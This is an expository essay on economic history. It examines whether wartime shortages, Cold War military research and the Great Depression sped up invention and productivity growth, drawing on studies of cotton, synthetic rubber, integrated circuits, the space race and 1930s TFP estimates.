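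Cotton prices provide separate evidence. When India's share of British cotton imports rose to 74 per cent in 1862, its cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected. But its relative price began to recover that October, returned to its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed there or higher until the mid-1870s. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors paid little attention to these small sources, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. The model predicts this pattern if Indian and American cotton were close substitutes, although Hanlon could not estimate the elasticity of substitution precisely.

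Hanlon also accepts that firms may have thought of improvements through learning by doing, as they built more machines for Indian cotton, rather than in response to expected profits. Either way, the shortage changed what people invented, but it's less clear that Britain became more inventive overall. Patents for preparing and spinning rose, but patents in other fields did not, and Hanlon did not estimate how many there would have been without the war. British spinners may not have gained much either, since they had largely returned to American cotton by the late 1870s. He suggests that the main beneficiaries may have been mills in continental Europe and Asia that depended more on Indian cotton.

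### French mills behind a blockade

The Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15 disrupted British trade with some parts of the French Empire more than others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used these differences to study mechanised cotton spinning, in which Britain was far ahead. Regions that the wars protected more from British competition expanded mechanised spinning more than those that remained exposed. They kept their lead in spinning after the peace. Their industry also produced more per person until the second half of the nineteenth century.

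According to an abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, firms in regions with more spinning capacity after the war were also more productive 30 years later. French exports of cotton goods rose substantially once peace came, so the mills were not surviving only because customers had no alternative. The regions' lead is good evidence that the effects of a temporary barrier can outlast it.

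But the French mills were installing the kind of machines Britain already had. A new French mill would have had higher costs than an experienced British one, and the blockade gave it time to learn before it had to compete. This raised French productivity without advancing the technological frontier, and French customers had to do without cheap British yarn during the blockade. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that the argument for such protection works only for countries behind the frontier. A leading producer has already had its chance to learn. A country cut off from advanced chips by export controls is closer to France's position than to Britain's.

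### Sailors and threshing machines

Britain had its own shortage, of workers, during these wars because so many men were in uniform. In 1809 the army, militia and navy employed about 441,000 men, nearly 15 per cent of the men of prime working age in England and Wales. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) studies whether the loss of these men led farmers to buy machines. Mechanical threshers, which separate grain from straw, had existed for decades, but few farmers used them.

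In *Where have all the workers gone?*, Caprettini and colleagues recorded the location of every labour-saving machine mentioned in more than 20,000 newspaper advertisements for farm sales and leases. Areas that sent more men to war had higher wages and more machines. This correlation alone is weak evidence that labour shortages led farms to adopt machines, since machines could also have put labourers out of work and driven them to enlist.

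*Fighting for Growth* therefore compared places by their distance from deep water. The navy's largest ships could recruit only where the sea was deep enough for them to approach, which had little to do with farming. Among places within 15 km of the coast, those nearer deep water lost more men to the navy and adopted more machines. Doubling recruitment led to about one extra machine in an area. An earlier version of the paper found only a weak link between recruitment and machines that did not save labour. This makes it less likely that deep water led to more machines simply by helping farmers prosper.

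The effect was larger in places where young men had trained as millwrights, wheelwrights or watchmakers before the wars, because these craftsmen could build and repair the machines. Mokyr doubts that expensive labour explains the Industrial Revolution and gives more weight to these skills. The results partly support him.

Caprettini also suggests that frequent wars may explain why Britain industrialised first, but the evidence doesn't establish this. It shows that farmers bought more of a machine that already existed, and it compares English districts with one another rather than Britain at war with Britain at peace. Nef's main examples of industrial progress, coke and the steam engine, came from other industries and earlier decades.

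### Synthetic rubber

The American rubber programme of 1942–45 is the usual example of a shortage that produced a new industry. By April 1942 Japan had cut off about 97 per cent of American supplies of natural rubber. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts the stockpile that month at about 634,000 long tons, less than the country had used in 1941.

German firms already made a synthetic rubber, Buna-S, from butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights through an agreement with the German company IG Farben, and the tyre makers Goodrich and Goodyear had developed similar products. Factories already made styrene commercially, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so American firms had little experience making it in bulk.

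The US government paid for 51 synthetic rubber plants, which private firms designed and ran. They produced about 3,700 tons of the main type of synthetic rubber in 1942, 182,000 in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and 756,000 in 1945, according to PSLC, a teaching site about polymers. American Affairs counts the programme among the most successful industrial policies in American history.

Field is much less impressed, partly because the programme started late. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, cancelled an early plan in February 1941 to avoid wasting public money, and no butadiene plant was under construction when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Officials had also designed the programme around petroleum, as Standard Oil wanted, although the company's process was untested. They later added plants that made butadiene from alcohol. These were simpler to build and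 had produced about three-quarters of the butadiene by June 1944.

Synthetic rubber did not end the shortage either. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product, and the blend needed up to a third more labour in the last stage of tyre-making. This added to the wartime fall in manufacturing productivity. Aircraft tyres still needed natural rubber, and by the end of 1944 the country had only about 94,000 long tons of it left.

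Field estimates that the plants cost $700 million to build and about $1.46 billion to run for two years, for a total of $2.16 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project. American Affairs puts the cost at about a third of the Manhattan Project's, but it seems to count only construction. Field calculates that the government could instead have bought the same weight of natural rubber before the war for $600 million and stored it for $180 million.

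Field's calculation assumes that natural rubber would have stayed at 20 cents a pound while the United States bought an extra 1.34 million long tons, more than it imported in 1941. He argues that growers had plenty of spare capacity, but such large orders would probably have raised the price, and ships were scarce. Even at twice the price, the stockpile would have cost about $1.4 billion, well below the cost of the synthetic rubber programme.

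Unlike a stockpile, the wartime programme left the United States with the basis of a commercially successful synthetic rubber industry, which the government sold to private firms after the Korean War. The government also paid companies and universities to work together on better rubbers from 1942 to 1956, but *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (Morris, 2017) concludes that this research effort ultimately failed and that competition would have been a better spur to innovation. Synthetic rubber did not fully replace natural rubber. When the Korean War began in 1950, the government again rushed to buy natural rubber, although it still owned the wartime plants.

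The shortage brought known chemistry into mass production years earlier than the market probably would have. The programme is often called a "miracle", but it produced less new science than that word implies.

### Seized patents

War can also give inventors access to knowledge that the law had kept from them. After entering the First World War, the US government seized 4,706 American patents owned by Germans and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Any genuine American firm could apply for a licence, and licensees paid a royalty.

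*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) uses nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare fields where the government had issued licences with fields where it had not. American invention rose by about 20 per cent more in the licensed fields. The study counts new patents, so this increase was more than the copying of German products. But some of it may have come from chemists moving from other fields, and the estimate would also be too high if a tariff favoured the licensed fields.

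Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that licensing was associated with a 28 per cent rise in German invention. They think the true effect may have been larger, because wartime demands meant that the licensed fields were ones where German invention would otherwise have done worse. Losing their patents could have led German firms to give up on those fields, since they could no longer count on the profits, but new American competitors also gave them a reason to invent more.

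Seizing the patents therefore does not seem to have reduced invention on either side. Repeating the policy could still be risky, because German firms had made the original inventions without expecting to lose them. A company that expected governments to take its patents in every war might do less research.

### When a shortage leads to something useful

Need alone was often not enough. In Nef's example, armies were short of metal for decades while ironmasters made little use of coke smelting.

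The first condition is that a substitute must be within technical reach. Indian cotton needed better cleaning machines, which British engineers knew how to design, and German chemists had already made synthetic rubber. Henry Ford had no comparable technical knowledge to build on when he began trying to grow rubber in Brazil in 1928. He had money and many years, but a leaf disease killed the trees, and in 1945 his company sold the land at a loss of about $20 million.

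The second condition is time. British patents for simple changes to carding machines came within the first year or so of the cotton shortage, while patents for gins, which were often entirely new machines, peaked in 1863–64. Some substitutes can't be hurried. In 1910, guayule, a desert shrub, supplied the rubber for almost a fifth of American rubber goods. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, recommended subsidising it in case war cut off Asian supplies, but the government did nothing. Congress paid for planting in March 1942, but the shrub takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it had yielded much rubber.

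Finally, someone has to buy the substitute for long enough to repay the inventor. In wartime the US government accepted synthetic rubber at 36 cents a pound, whereas natural rubber had averaged nearer 10 cents in peacetime, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*. British machine makers had no such government customer in the 1860s, but many people expected the end of slavery to keep American cotton scarce long after the Civil War. Hanlon thinks this expectation was important in persuading them to invest in new machine designs.

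## Did Cold War military research speed up civilian technology?

During the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991, the American armed forces bought many new products at high prices until factories had learned to make them cheaply. Synthetic rubber had needed the same kind of buyer. The armed forces also paid for much of the research behind the new products.

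### Ruttan's argument

Vernon Ruttan argued in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites would each have reached civilian customers substantially later without defence research and purchasing. Economists call these general purpose technologies because firms in many industries use them and build further inventions on them.

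Ruttan argued that private companies have weak incentives to develop radically new technology. A company may wait twenty years for a profit, which few companies' investors will accept, and much of the benefit will go to other firms. A defence ministry wants the weapon rather than a profit, so it can pay for the early years. Ruttan put more weight on purchases than on research grants, because large orders gave manufacturers experience and so cut their costs while the product was still too expensive for civilians.

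Air Force work helped Boeing develop its first jet airliner, the 707. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers wanted to build a jet airliner, but the company doubted that early sales would cover the cost of development. It solved the problem by winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight. For the later 747, Boeing started from a design for a military transport that had lost an Air Force competition in 1965.

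Ruttan called the military programmes "inordinately expensive" and added that in most cases nobody had calculated whether they were worth the money even as defence. In his 2006 lecture on the book, he gave no estimate of how many years they had saved.

### Would the technologies have come anyway?

Ruttan chose technologies that turned out to matter, and he did not count the military projects that led nowhere or the civilian research that the same engineers might have done. In some of his own cases, private inventors moved first. The review *Is war necessary for economic growth?* on the blog Nintil retells his history of the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both began developing with their own resources. The British Air Ministry at first thought Whittle's proposal too radical and worried that jets would take money from propeller engines. The American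 government's aeronautics committee had dismissed jet propulsion in 1923 because it would burn too much fuel. Government money became important later, when the engines needed expensive development.

Military buyers can also settle on one design too early. In 1950 the US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, and that choice led directly to the country's first large civilian nuclear plant. Seven prototype power plants of various designs were running in 1962, but by the mid-1960s the industry had stopped experimenting and settled on two kinds of water-cooled reactor. Expansion had halted by the end of the 1970s, amid worries about safety, health and the environment. The Navy sped up nuclear power, but a slower start might have left time to find a design that suited electricity companies better.

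Biotechnology is the best evidence that civilian funding could have achieved what military funding did. For more than thirty years from the late 1930s, private foundations, the National Institutes of Health and other mostly civilian agencies paid for nearly all the research behind it. Drug companies became involved in the 1970s, and defence agencies that wanted to study biological weapons had to go to the universities for expertise. Ruttan described this history himself and treated it as a major exception.

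Ruttan reasonably argued that, outside health and farming, American attempts to fund commercial technology directly rarely lasted. Congress let one programme die during the Vietnam War and attacked several more after the 1994 elections. Civilian agencies could have paid for early computers, but it is doubtful that Congress would have given them the money. Ruttan's claim about timing is therefore stronger than his critics allow, although it depends on American politics rather than on any special property of military research.

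### How integrated circuits reached civilian buyers

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the private American telephone company AT&T, made the first transistor in 1947 while looking for better parts for communication systems. The Army Signal Corps then paid for much of the transistor's development. By 1953 it was funding about half of Bell's transistor work, and it also helped build factories for several manufacturers.

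By the late 1950s, engineers could design circuits with thousands of transistors, but workers still had to wire them together by hand. The armed forces badly wanted a solution and paid for several. The Signal Corps supported small stackable modules, and the Air Force supported a scheme to build whole circuits out of new materials, but neither became the industry standard. Two companies developed the integrated circuit with their own money. Jack Kilby built a crude one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor followed in 1959 with a version that factories could make in bulk, using a process developed by his colleague Jean Hoerni.

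The first chips cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, so ordinary customers had little reason to buy them. Missile and spacecraft builders had more reason, because every kilogram of electronics reduced range or payload. In 1962 the Air Force chose Texas Instruments chips for the guidance computer of an improved Minuteman, its main land-based nuclear missile. That year, MIT engineers chose Fairchild's chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. According to Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022), the Minuteman programme took a fifth of all the chips sold in 1965.

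The economist John Tilton collected figures for these years in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971):

| Year | Average price of a chip | American output | Military share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100 per cent |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85 per cent |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53 per cent |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37 per cent |

Dividing the value of output by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and about 134 million in 1968. In the early years most of the chips on each slice of silicon were faulty, and manufacturers learned from experience how to waste fewer. The Defense Department also spread this knowledge through "second sourcing", its policy of having more than one company supply the same part. The first company had to share its design, which brought new firms into the industry.

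Civilian demand grew as chip prices fell, and within about ten years the military had become one customer among many. Fairchild cut its prices steeply in the mid-1960s to attract computer makers. It sometimes sold chips for less than they then cost to produce because it expected higher volume to bring costs down. By 1968 civilians bought nearly $200 million worth of chips, more than the armed forces did. Intel designed its first microprocessor, introduced in 1971, for a Japanese maker of desk calculators.

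Without Minuteman and Apollo, chips would probably still have come, since computer makers had the same wiring problem. But computer makers weren't ready to buy chips in the early 1960s. IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, used modules containing separate transistors because IBM thought integrated circuits too risky. Chip makers needed customers at $50 a chip before they could bring the price down to $2, so the delay would probably have been a few years rather than decades.

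The size of the military's role before 1960 is less certain. Ruttan estimated that defence made up almost 80 per cent of all American semiconductor sales in 1960, while Tilton put the share at about half.

### Computers and the ARPANET

Military agencies were also the main early customers for computers. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the University of Pennsylvania's general-purpose electronic computer, and ENIAC's first program was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. IBM entered the business because of the Korean War, with a machine it first called the Defense Calculator. It then built computers for SAGE, an Air Force system for tracking enemy bombers, and Ruttan thought this contract was critical to IBM's decision to make a commercial computer with transistors. By the mid-1960s IBM was designing one family of machines for both military and commercial buyers.

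The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency created the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. It linked distant computers by packet switching, which splits messages into small pieces that are routed separately through the network. The agency contracted a small Massachusetts company to build the switching machines, and the company designed them within nine months. A public demonstration in October 1972 convinced doubters in the telephone and computer industries. But a quarter of a century passed before ordinary people used the network much, and its sponsors had not expected personal email to be its main use.

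Ruttan believed that no other organisation would have provided the money and expertise. But Donald Davies and his colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a civilian government institute, worked out packet switching independently in the mid-1960s. They built a small network, but Britain did not fund a national version. Here too, the idea did not depend on the military, though the military provided the large early budget.

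### Does defence research take scientists from other work?

Training a physicist takes about ten years, so the supply of researchers grows slowly. When defence agencies increase their budgets, part of the extra money goes to higher pay for existing researchers, which crowds out private research.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee compared American researchers' pay with changes in federal spending on research and development. He found that pay rose significantly when spending rose, above all in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates, which assume every extra dollar buys more research, could overstate the effect of government funding by 30 to 50 per cent.

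For example, suppose an agency raises its budget from $100 million to $110 million and researchers' pay rises by 3 per cent. The agency spends 10 per cent more but gets only about 6.8 per cent more research. Companies without government contracts also have to pay 3 per cent more, so they get less research from the same budget. The loss should be largest when spending rises suddenly, and should shrink as higher pay attracts more students.

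More recent evidence points the other way for private research as a whole. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared industries across the rich countries of the OECD and also studied individual French firms. Governments may support industries that are already doing well, or ones that are failing, so a simple comparison could mislead. The study therefore used only the part of each industry's public funding that could be predicted from national defence budgets. When a country expands its military research, for example, aerospace usually gets much more of the money than food processing, whatever the prospects of either industry.

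Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry led firms there to increase their own by 5 to 6 per cent. The effect in money depends on how much each side spends. If firms spend $100 million and the government $20 million, an extra $2 million of public money brings $5 million to $6 million of private money. If the amounts are reversed, an extra $10 million brings only $1 million to $1.2 million. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and productivity improved.

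A 2019 draft addressed Goolsbee's concern and found that firms had hired more research workers, not just paid them more. But the comparison cannot show how many of those workers came from research in other industries. Goolsbee's evidence is therefore a good reason to expect defence spending to produce less new research than its size suggests, but not to think that it replaces private research one for one.

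### The space race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States set up its civilian space agency, NASA, the next year and in 1961 set the goal of putting a man on the Moon. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices, and the programme employed more than 400,000 people at its peak. About 90 per cent of them worked for private contractors, and fewer than 2 per cent at universities.

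In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) measured the effect on the economy by following manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA had looked for companies that already had useful skills, so its contractors might have grown quickly without it. Kantor and Whalley therefore used a list of space technologies that did not depend on NASA's choices, taken from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They searched American patents from before 1958 for these technologies to find which industries in each county had the right skills before the race began. They then compared the growth of these local industries with that of others, before and after Sputnik.

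The American Economic Association's interview with both economists, *Technological spillovers* (2025), gives the main results. In the favoured local industries, employment, capital and the value of output grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others, but productivity hardly changed. Neighbouring counties and other industries in the same county gained little. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, and the effect was not much larger by the early 1990s. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, compares the 30 cents with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

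The size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2023 draft by Kantor and Whalley, each dollar spent on the space race added about $1.60 to output, roughly what economists have found for other public spending. In both versions of the paper, space race spending raised output no more than ordinary public spending did.

Comparing counties also misses any benefit that reached all of them, such as the cheaper chips that Apollo's orders helped bring about. According to the draft, its estimates probably understate the spillovers because they leave out NASA's own laboratories, its work with universities, and any benefits outside US manufacturing. Kantor thinks the programme mostly combined existing ideas faster than would otherwise have happened, which is close to what it did for integrated circuits.

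### Defence research against civilian research

National figures can capture benefits that reach every county. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tracked the research funding that Congress approved for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They used approvals instead of spending because agencies often spend the money years later, after companies have already reacted to the news.

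Congress sometimes raises research budgets to fight a recession, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the research spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore used budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find the reasons for 257 large budget changes between 1947 and 2019, and excluded 46 that had responded to short-term economic conditions. They then tracked productivity over the fifteen years after each remaining change.

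Civilian research had a slow but large effect. An increase in civilian research that raised the government's stock of research by 1 per cent did almost nothing to total factor productivity for several years, then lifted it by about 0.2 per cent by the end of the fifteen years. Some of this gain was indirect, because states and cities also built more schools, universities and roads. After removing the effect of that construction, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that a 1 per cent larger stock of government research raises business output by about 0.11 per cent.

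The rate of return depends on the size of the research stock. Government research capital averaged about 6.6 per cent of GDP after the war, so a 1 per cent increase in it is worth 0.066 per cent of GDP. If that increase adds about 0.11 per cent to output each year, the annual return is roughly 0.11 ÷ 0.066, or 167 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculated a return of between 140 and 210 per cent, and they credit civilian government research with at least a fifth of business TFP growth since the war.

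One study found little evidence that defence research produced a lasting rise in productivity within fifteen years, though its estimates varied so much that the benefit could have been sizeable or zero. Defence research could have a weaker effect than civilian research because secrecy stops other firms from using the results. Also, most of the extra defence funding went to developing and improving products, whereas increases in civilian funding paid for more basic research and more work at universities.

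Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate for civilian research also needs some caution. NASA received most of the extra civilian money, and its budget grew fastest in the 1960s, when American productivity was growing quickly anyway. They allowed for earlier productivity trends and for share prices, which should reflect investors' hopes about new technology, but a few years after Sputnik still strongly influence the result.

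Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico took a more favourable view of military spending in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (2025), using 125 years of American data. They found that military build-ups raised output and productivity for many years because the government spent a larger share of its budget on research during them. Public research unrelated to war had similar effects. Other public investment had shorter-lived effects, and ordinary government consumption had little effect at any time. This suggests that the gains came mainly from the research rather than the weapons.

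### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Moretti and colleagues mainly measured private research spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that this spending rose after increases in defence research, but the rise later reversed. Firms can therefore spend more on research for several years without a detectable gain in national productivity, especially if the extra money goes towards preparing to win the next defence contract.

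The length and period of the data also matter. Antolin-Diaz and Surico's data cover both world wars, when military research budgets started from almost nothing and paid for work on penicillin and radar. Fieldhouse and Mertens's data begin in 1948, when the United States already had a large defence research system, so an extra dollar may have bought less. Their fifteen-year window could also be too short, since OSRD's clusters were still increasing their lead more than twenty years after its contracts ended.

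But the largest difference is between average spending and the best cases. Ruttan's six technologies were unusual because the military bought them when they were new, civilians had similar needs, and suppliers could sell the same product to both. Most defence research does not meet these conditions because it improves weapons, such as missiles or submarines, that have no civilian equivalent. The average return can therefore be low even though a few purchases were very successful, and a country that doubled its defence research budget would mostly get more research with average returns.

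The evidence suggests that civilian research speeds up civilian technology more than military research does. Military purchasing helps most when a working invention is still too expensive for ordinary customers, as integrated circuits were at first.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union put a much larger share of its scientists into military work than the United States did, and in some fields it matched or beat American technology, launching the first satellite and the first person into space. Its civilian industries gained little. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They found only tentative evidence that defence spending contributed, and put more blame on continued investment in machines that the labour force could make little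 use of.

The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and built a town near Moscow, Zelenograd, for microelectronics. But in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 rather than develop its own designs, which left its computer industry permanently behind the American one. The military took the best components and kept its methods secret. A Soviet engineer who saw a civilian use for a missile part could not leave to start a company, and factory managers with output targets had no reason to risk trying the part. In the United States, Fairchild could cut its prices and look for new customers. The same kind of military demand had very different results in the two countries, which weakens any claim that military research produces civilian technology by itself.

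Military research did have lasting effects in particular places. From the 1930s onwards, the Soviet government created science cities, towns built around research institutes, mostly for military, nuclear and space work. *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) compares each city with Russian towns that were similar when the government chose it. Today the science cities have more highly educated workers, more research and computing jobs, more international patents and more productive economies than the comparison towns.

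Skilled people seem to have stayed in the cities, or attracted others like them, even after state funding collapsed and many Soviet scientists emigrated. But the government had brought in scientists from elsewhere, so some of the cities' advantage is a loss to other places. Officials may also have picked towns with strengths that do not appear in the old records.

### Rearmament since 2022

European governments began to rearm after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and some politicians now present defence spending as a way to revive growth. In *Guns and Growth* (2025), a report for Germany's Kiel Institute, Ethan Ilzetzki, who studied the wartime aircraft plants, estimated that raising European defence spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP could increase GDP by 0.9 to 1.5 per cent, if governments bought advanced weapons from European producers instead of importing them from the United States.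 A temporary increase in military spending of 1 per cent of GDP could also raise long-run productivity by about a quarter of 1 per cent, through research and learning by doing.

These gains are modest for the money. An extra 1.5 per cent of GDP in military spending would raise GDP by at most the same amount, and much of that increase would be the weapons themselves. Ilzetzki's conditions are also hard to meet, because European armies buy heavily from American companies and spend a much smaller share of their budgets on research than the United States does. The productivity estimate relies on mixed historical evidence. During the Cold War build-ups, for example, American manufacturing productivity fell at first.

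How governments pay for rearmament could matter as much as what they buy. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, found that when the United States cut its deficits in recent decades, most of the cuts to research fell on defence, while civilian research largely escaped or even grew. They warn that cutting civilian research instead could do more harm to productivity. Taking money from university laboratories to pay for missiles would be such a cut, and the loss would take about ten years to appear in productivity figures.

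## Why did productivity grow so fast in the Great Depression?

Field's criticism of the wartime factories depends on how well American industry was doing before the war. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003), he claimed that TFP grew faster from 1929 to 1941 than in any other peacetime period of the century. He also claimed that firms and engineers built up a stock of techniques in those years that they had barely begun to use, and that these techniques later supplied much of the growth of the 1950s and 1960s.

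### Field's evidence

Field used yearly figures for American output, labour and capital from a 1961 book by the economist John Kendrick. These figures imply that TFP in the private economy outside farming grew by 2.02 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929 and by 2.31 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

Industrial research kept growing through the worst of the slump. Companies founded about 66 laboratories a year between 1919 and 1928 and 73 a year between 1929 and 1936. Manufacturers employed nearly 73 per cent more research scientists and engineers in 1933 than in 1929, even though they had laid off huge numbers of other workers. Du Pont's chemists developed nylon, Teflon and the clear plastic Lucite.

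Governments also kept building roads. Streets and highways were worth 6.5 per cent as much as all private buildings and equipment in 1929 and 10.7 per cent as much in 1941. Trucks carried 3.3 per cent of freight between cities in 1929 and 9.7 per cent in 1939, according to Bakker and colleagues. Better roads made trucks more useful, and Field thinks they raised the productivity of shops, wholesalers and house builders as well as hauliers.

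The railways were short of money, and their stock of capital shrank after 1931. They responded by reorganising their work and closing track. Their TFP grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 1.6 per cent in the 1920s.

Electricity companies did even better, with TFP growth of 5.6 per cent a year, more than twice the rate of the 1920s. Factories that bought their electricity gained too. Older factories used one large engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

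### Counting better-educated workers

Bakker and colleagues doubt that the 1930s were the best decade, mainly because of how Kendrick measured labour. He allowed for workers who moved into better-paid occupations, but not for workers who had more schooling than their predecessors in the same job. Suppose a woman with a high-school diploma replaces a bookkeeper who left school at 14. Kendrick would count the same amount of labour as before. Any extra output due to her schooling would appear as TFP growth, although the methods of bookkeeping have not changed.

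This matters a lot for the 1930s because American schooling was expanding so quickly. Only 11 per cent of Americans aged 14 to 17 attended high school in 1900, but 68 per cent did by 1938. Bakker and colleagues therefore weighted workers by education, age and sex, using wages from the 1940 census. They also gave more weight to equipment than to buildings, because equipment wears out faster and so has to earn more each year. For the private economy, including farming, they divided growth in output per hour between 1929 and 1941 as follows:

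| Part of growth in output per hour (percentage points a year) | Kendrick | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More and better capital per hour | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Better-qualified workers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| TFP | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| Total | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Education and other changes in the workforce account for about three-quarters of the drop in estimated TFP growth from 2.27 to 1.86 per cent. The lower estimate is still above the 1.63 per cent that Bakker and colleagues found for 1919–29, but below the official figures of 1.98 per cent for 1948–60 and 2.21 per cent for 1960–73, which economists had calculated in a similar way.

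Kendrick's method makes TFP growth look faster in every period, and most of all in the 1930s. It raises TFP's share of the growth in output per hour by 17 percentage points for 1929–41, 11 points for 1948–60 and 7 points for 1960–69. Comparing 1930s figures from Kendrick's method with 1950s figures from the newer method is therefore misleading.

The new estimates also give a different breakdown of growth by industry. TFP growth in manufacturing halved, from 4.7 per cent a year in the 1920s to 2.3 per cent in 1929–41, below Field's figure of 3.05 per cent. Retail and wholesale TFP growth rose from 0.9 to 3.4 per cent and made up more than a quarter of all TFP growth, while farming TFP growth rose from 1.1 to 2.5 per cent. Another quarter came from industries such as hotels and health care that Bakker and colleagues could not measure directly, so that part of the estimate is less reliable.

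### Why the end years matter

Kendrick concluded that total factor productivity grew more slowly in the 1930s than in the 1920s, at 1.6 per cent a year against 2 per cent. He measured growth only up to 1937, when 14.3 per cent of the labour force was out of work. Field used the same data to measure growth up to 1941 and got 2.27 per cent a year.

The four extra years matter because TFP is procyclical. In manufacturing, it fell between 1929 and 1933, then, as orders returned, rose faster than technology improved. Kendrick stopped in 1937, so he counted the whole fall but only part of the recovery.

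Field later argued that even 1941 was too early, since unemployment was still 9.9 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent in 1948. He estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers measured TFP by about 0.92 per cent. Full employment would then have raised TFP in 1941 by:

(9.9 − 3.8) × 0.92 = 5.6 per cent

Spread over twelve years, this adds 0.47 points a year and takes his growth rate from 2.31 to 2.78 per cent.

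Bakker and colleagues reject this correction. The unemployment figures Field used count people in government relief jobs as unemployed, and without them the rate in 1941 was about 6 per cent. That reduces the correction to 0.17 points a year. They doubt even this is justified, because hourly pay in manufacturing rose by 10.6 per cent in 1941 and consumer prices by 5 per cent, which suggests that employers were already running out of workers they wanted to hire. Many of the remaining unemployed had been out of work so long that they no longer held wages down.

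Three other choices could move the result by a few tenths of a point:

- Field's full correction for unemployment, in a later version that adds 0.43 points, would take the estimate from 1.86 to about 2.29 per cent and put the 1930s back in first place.
- Newer official output figures, which update the prices used for weighting every year, would add 0.23 points. Bakker and colleagues distrust them for a decade in which prices swung so much.
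- Gordon thinks firms kept old machines longer in the Depression than official statistics assume. If so, they had more capital than those statistics show, and TFP growth was 0.18 points lower.

Using both the smaller unemployment correction and the newer output figures would also put TFP growth in the 1930s slightly ahead of 1960–73, but Gordon's adjustment would put it behind again. The case against Field's ranking is good but not conclusive. In the published version of their paper (2019), Bakker and colleagues call it unlikely, rather than impossible, that the 1930s had the century's fastest TFP growth. Nobody in this dispute denies that TFP grew quickly for a decade that included a severe slump.

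### Did the slump cause the progress?

Field attributed the decade's productivity growth partly to "serendipity", because chemistry, aviation, electrical machinery and long-distance communication all happened to be advancing at once, largely independently of the Depression. He never claimed that the Depression caused most of the growth.

His figures support him. If the slump had set off the road building, the stock of roads should have grown faster after 1929, but its growth slowed from 6 per cent a year between 1925 and 1929 to 4.3 per cent between 1929 and 1941. Governments deserve credit for carrying on when private investment had collapsed, but they were continuing a programme that motorists had needed since the 1920s. Laboratories opened only slightly faster than before.

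Factories had also done much of their electrifying already. The power of their electric motors grew by 6.2 per cent a year in the 1920s and by 2.9 per cent in the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues found that industries that installed motors faster in the 1920s also had a larger increase in TFP growth. Each extra percentage point of growth in motor power per hour of work went with about 0.19 points of extra TFP growth. They found no such link in the 1930s. A broader measure that also included vehicles and other electrical equipment did show a link within manufacturing in the 1930s, but that result comes from only 19 industries, and the link disappeared when they included the rest of the economy.

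Railways are the best example of progress forced by the slump, since they did more with less equipment. The Depression also seems to have strengthened the effect of cheap electricity on some employers. In *The Labor Market Consequences of Electricity Adoption*, Morin (2015) studied concrete plants, which sell to local builders and so do not choose their location for its cheap power. Where electricity became cheaper for geographical reasons, plants used more electrical equipment and fewer workers but produced no more concrete. These effects were stronger in counties where the Depression was worse. Output per worker rose, but the workers these plants no longer needed had little chance of finding other jobs.

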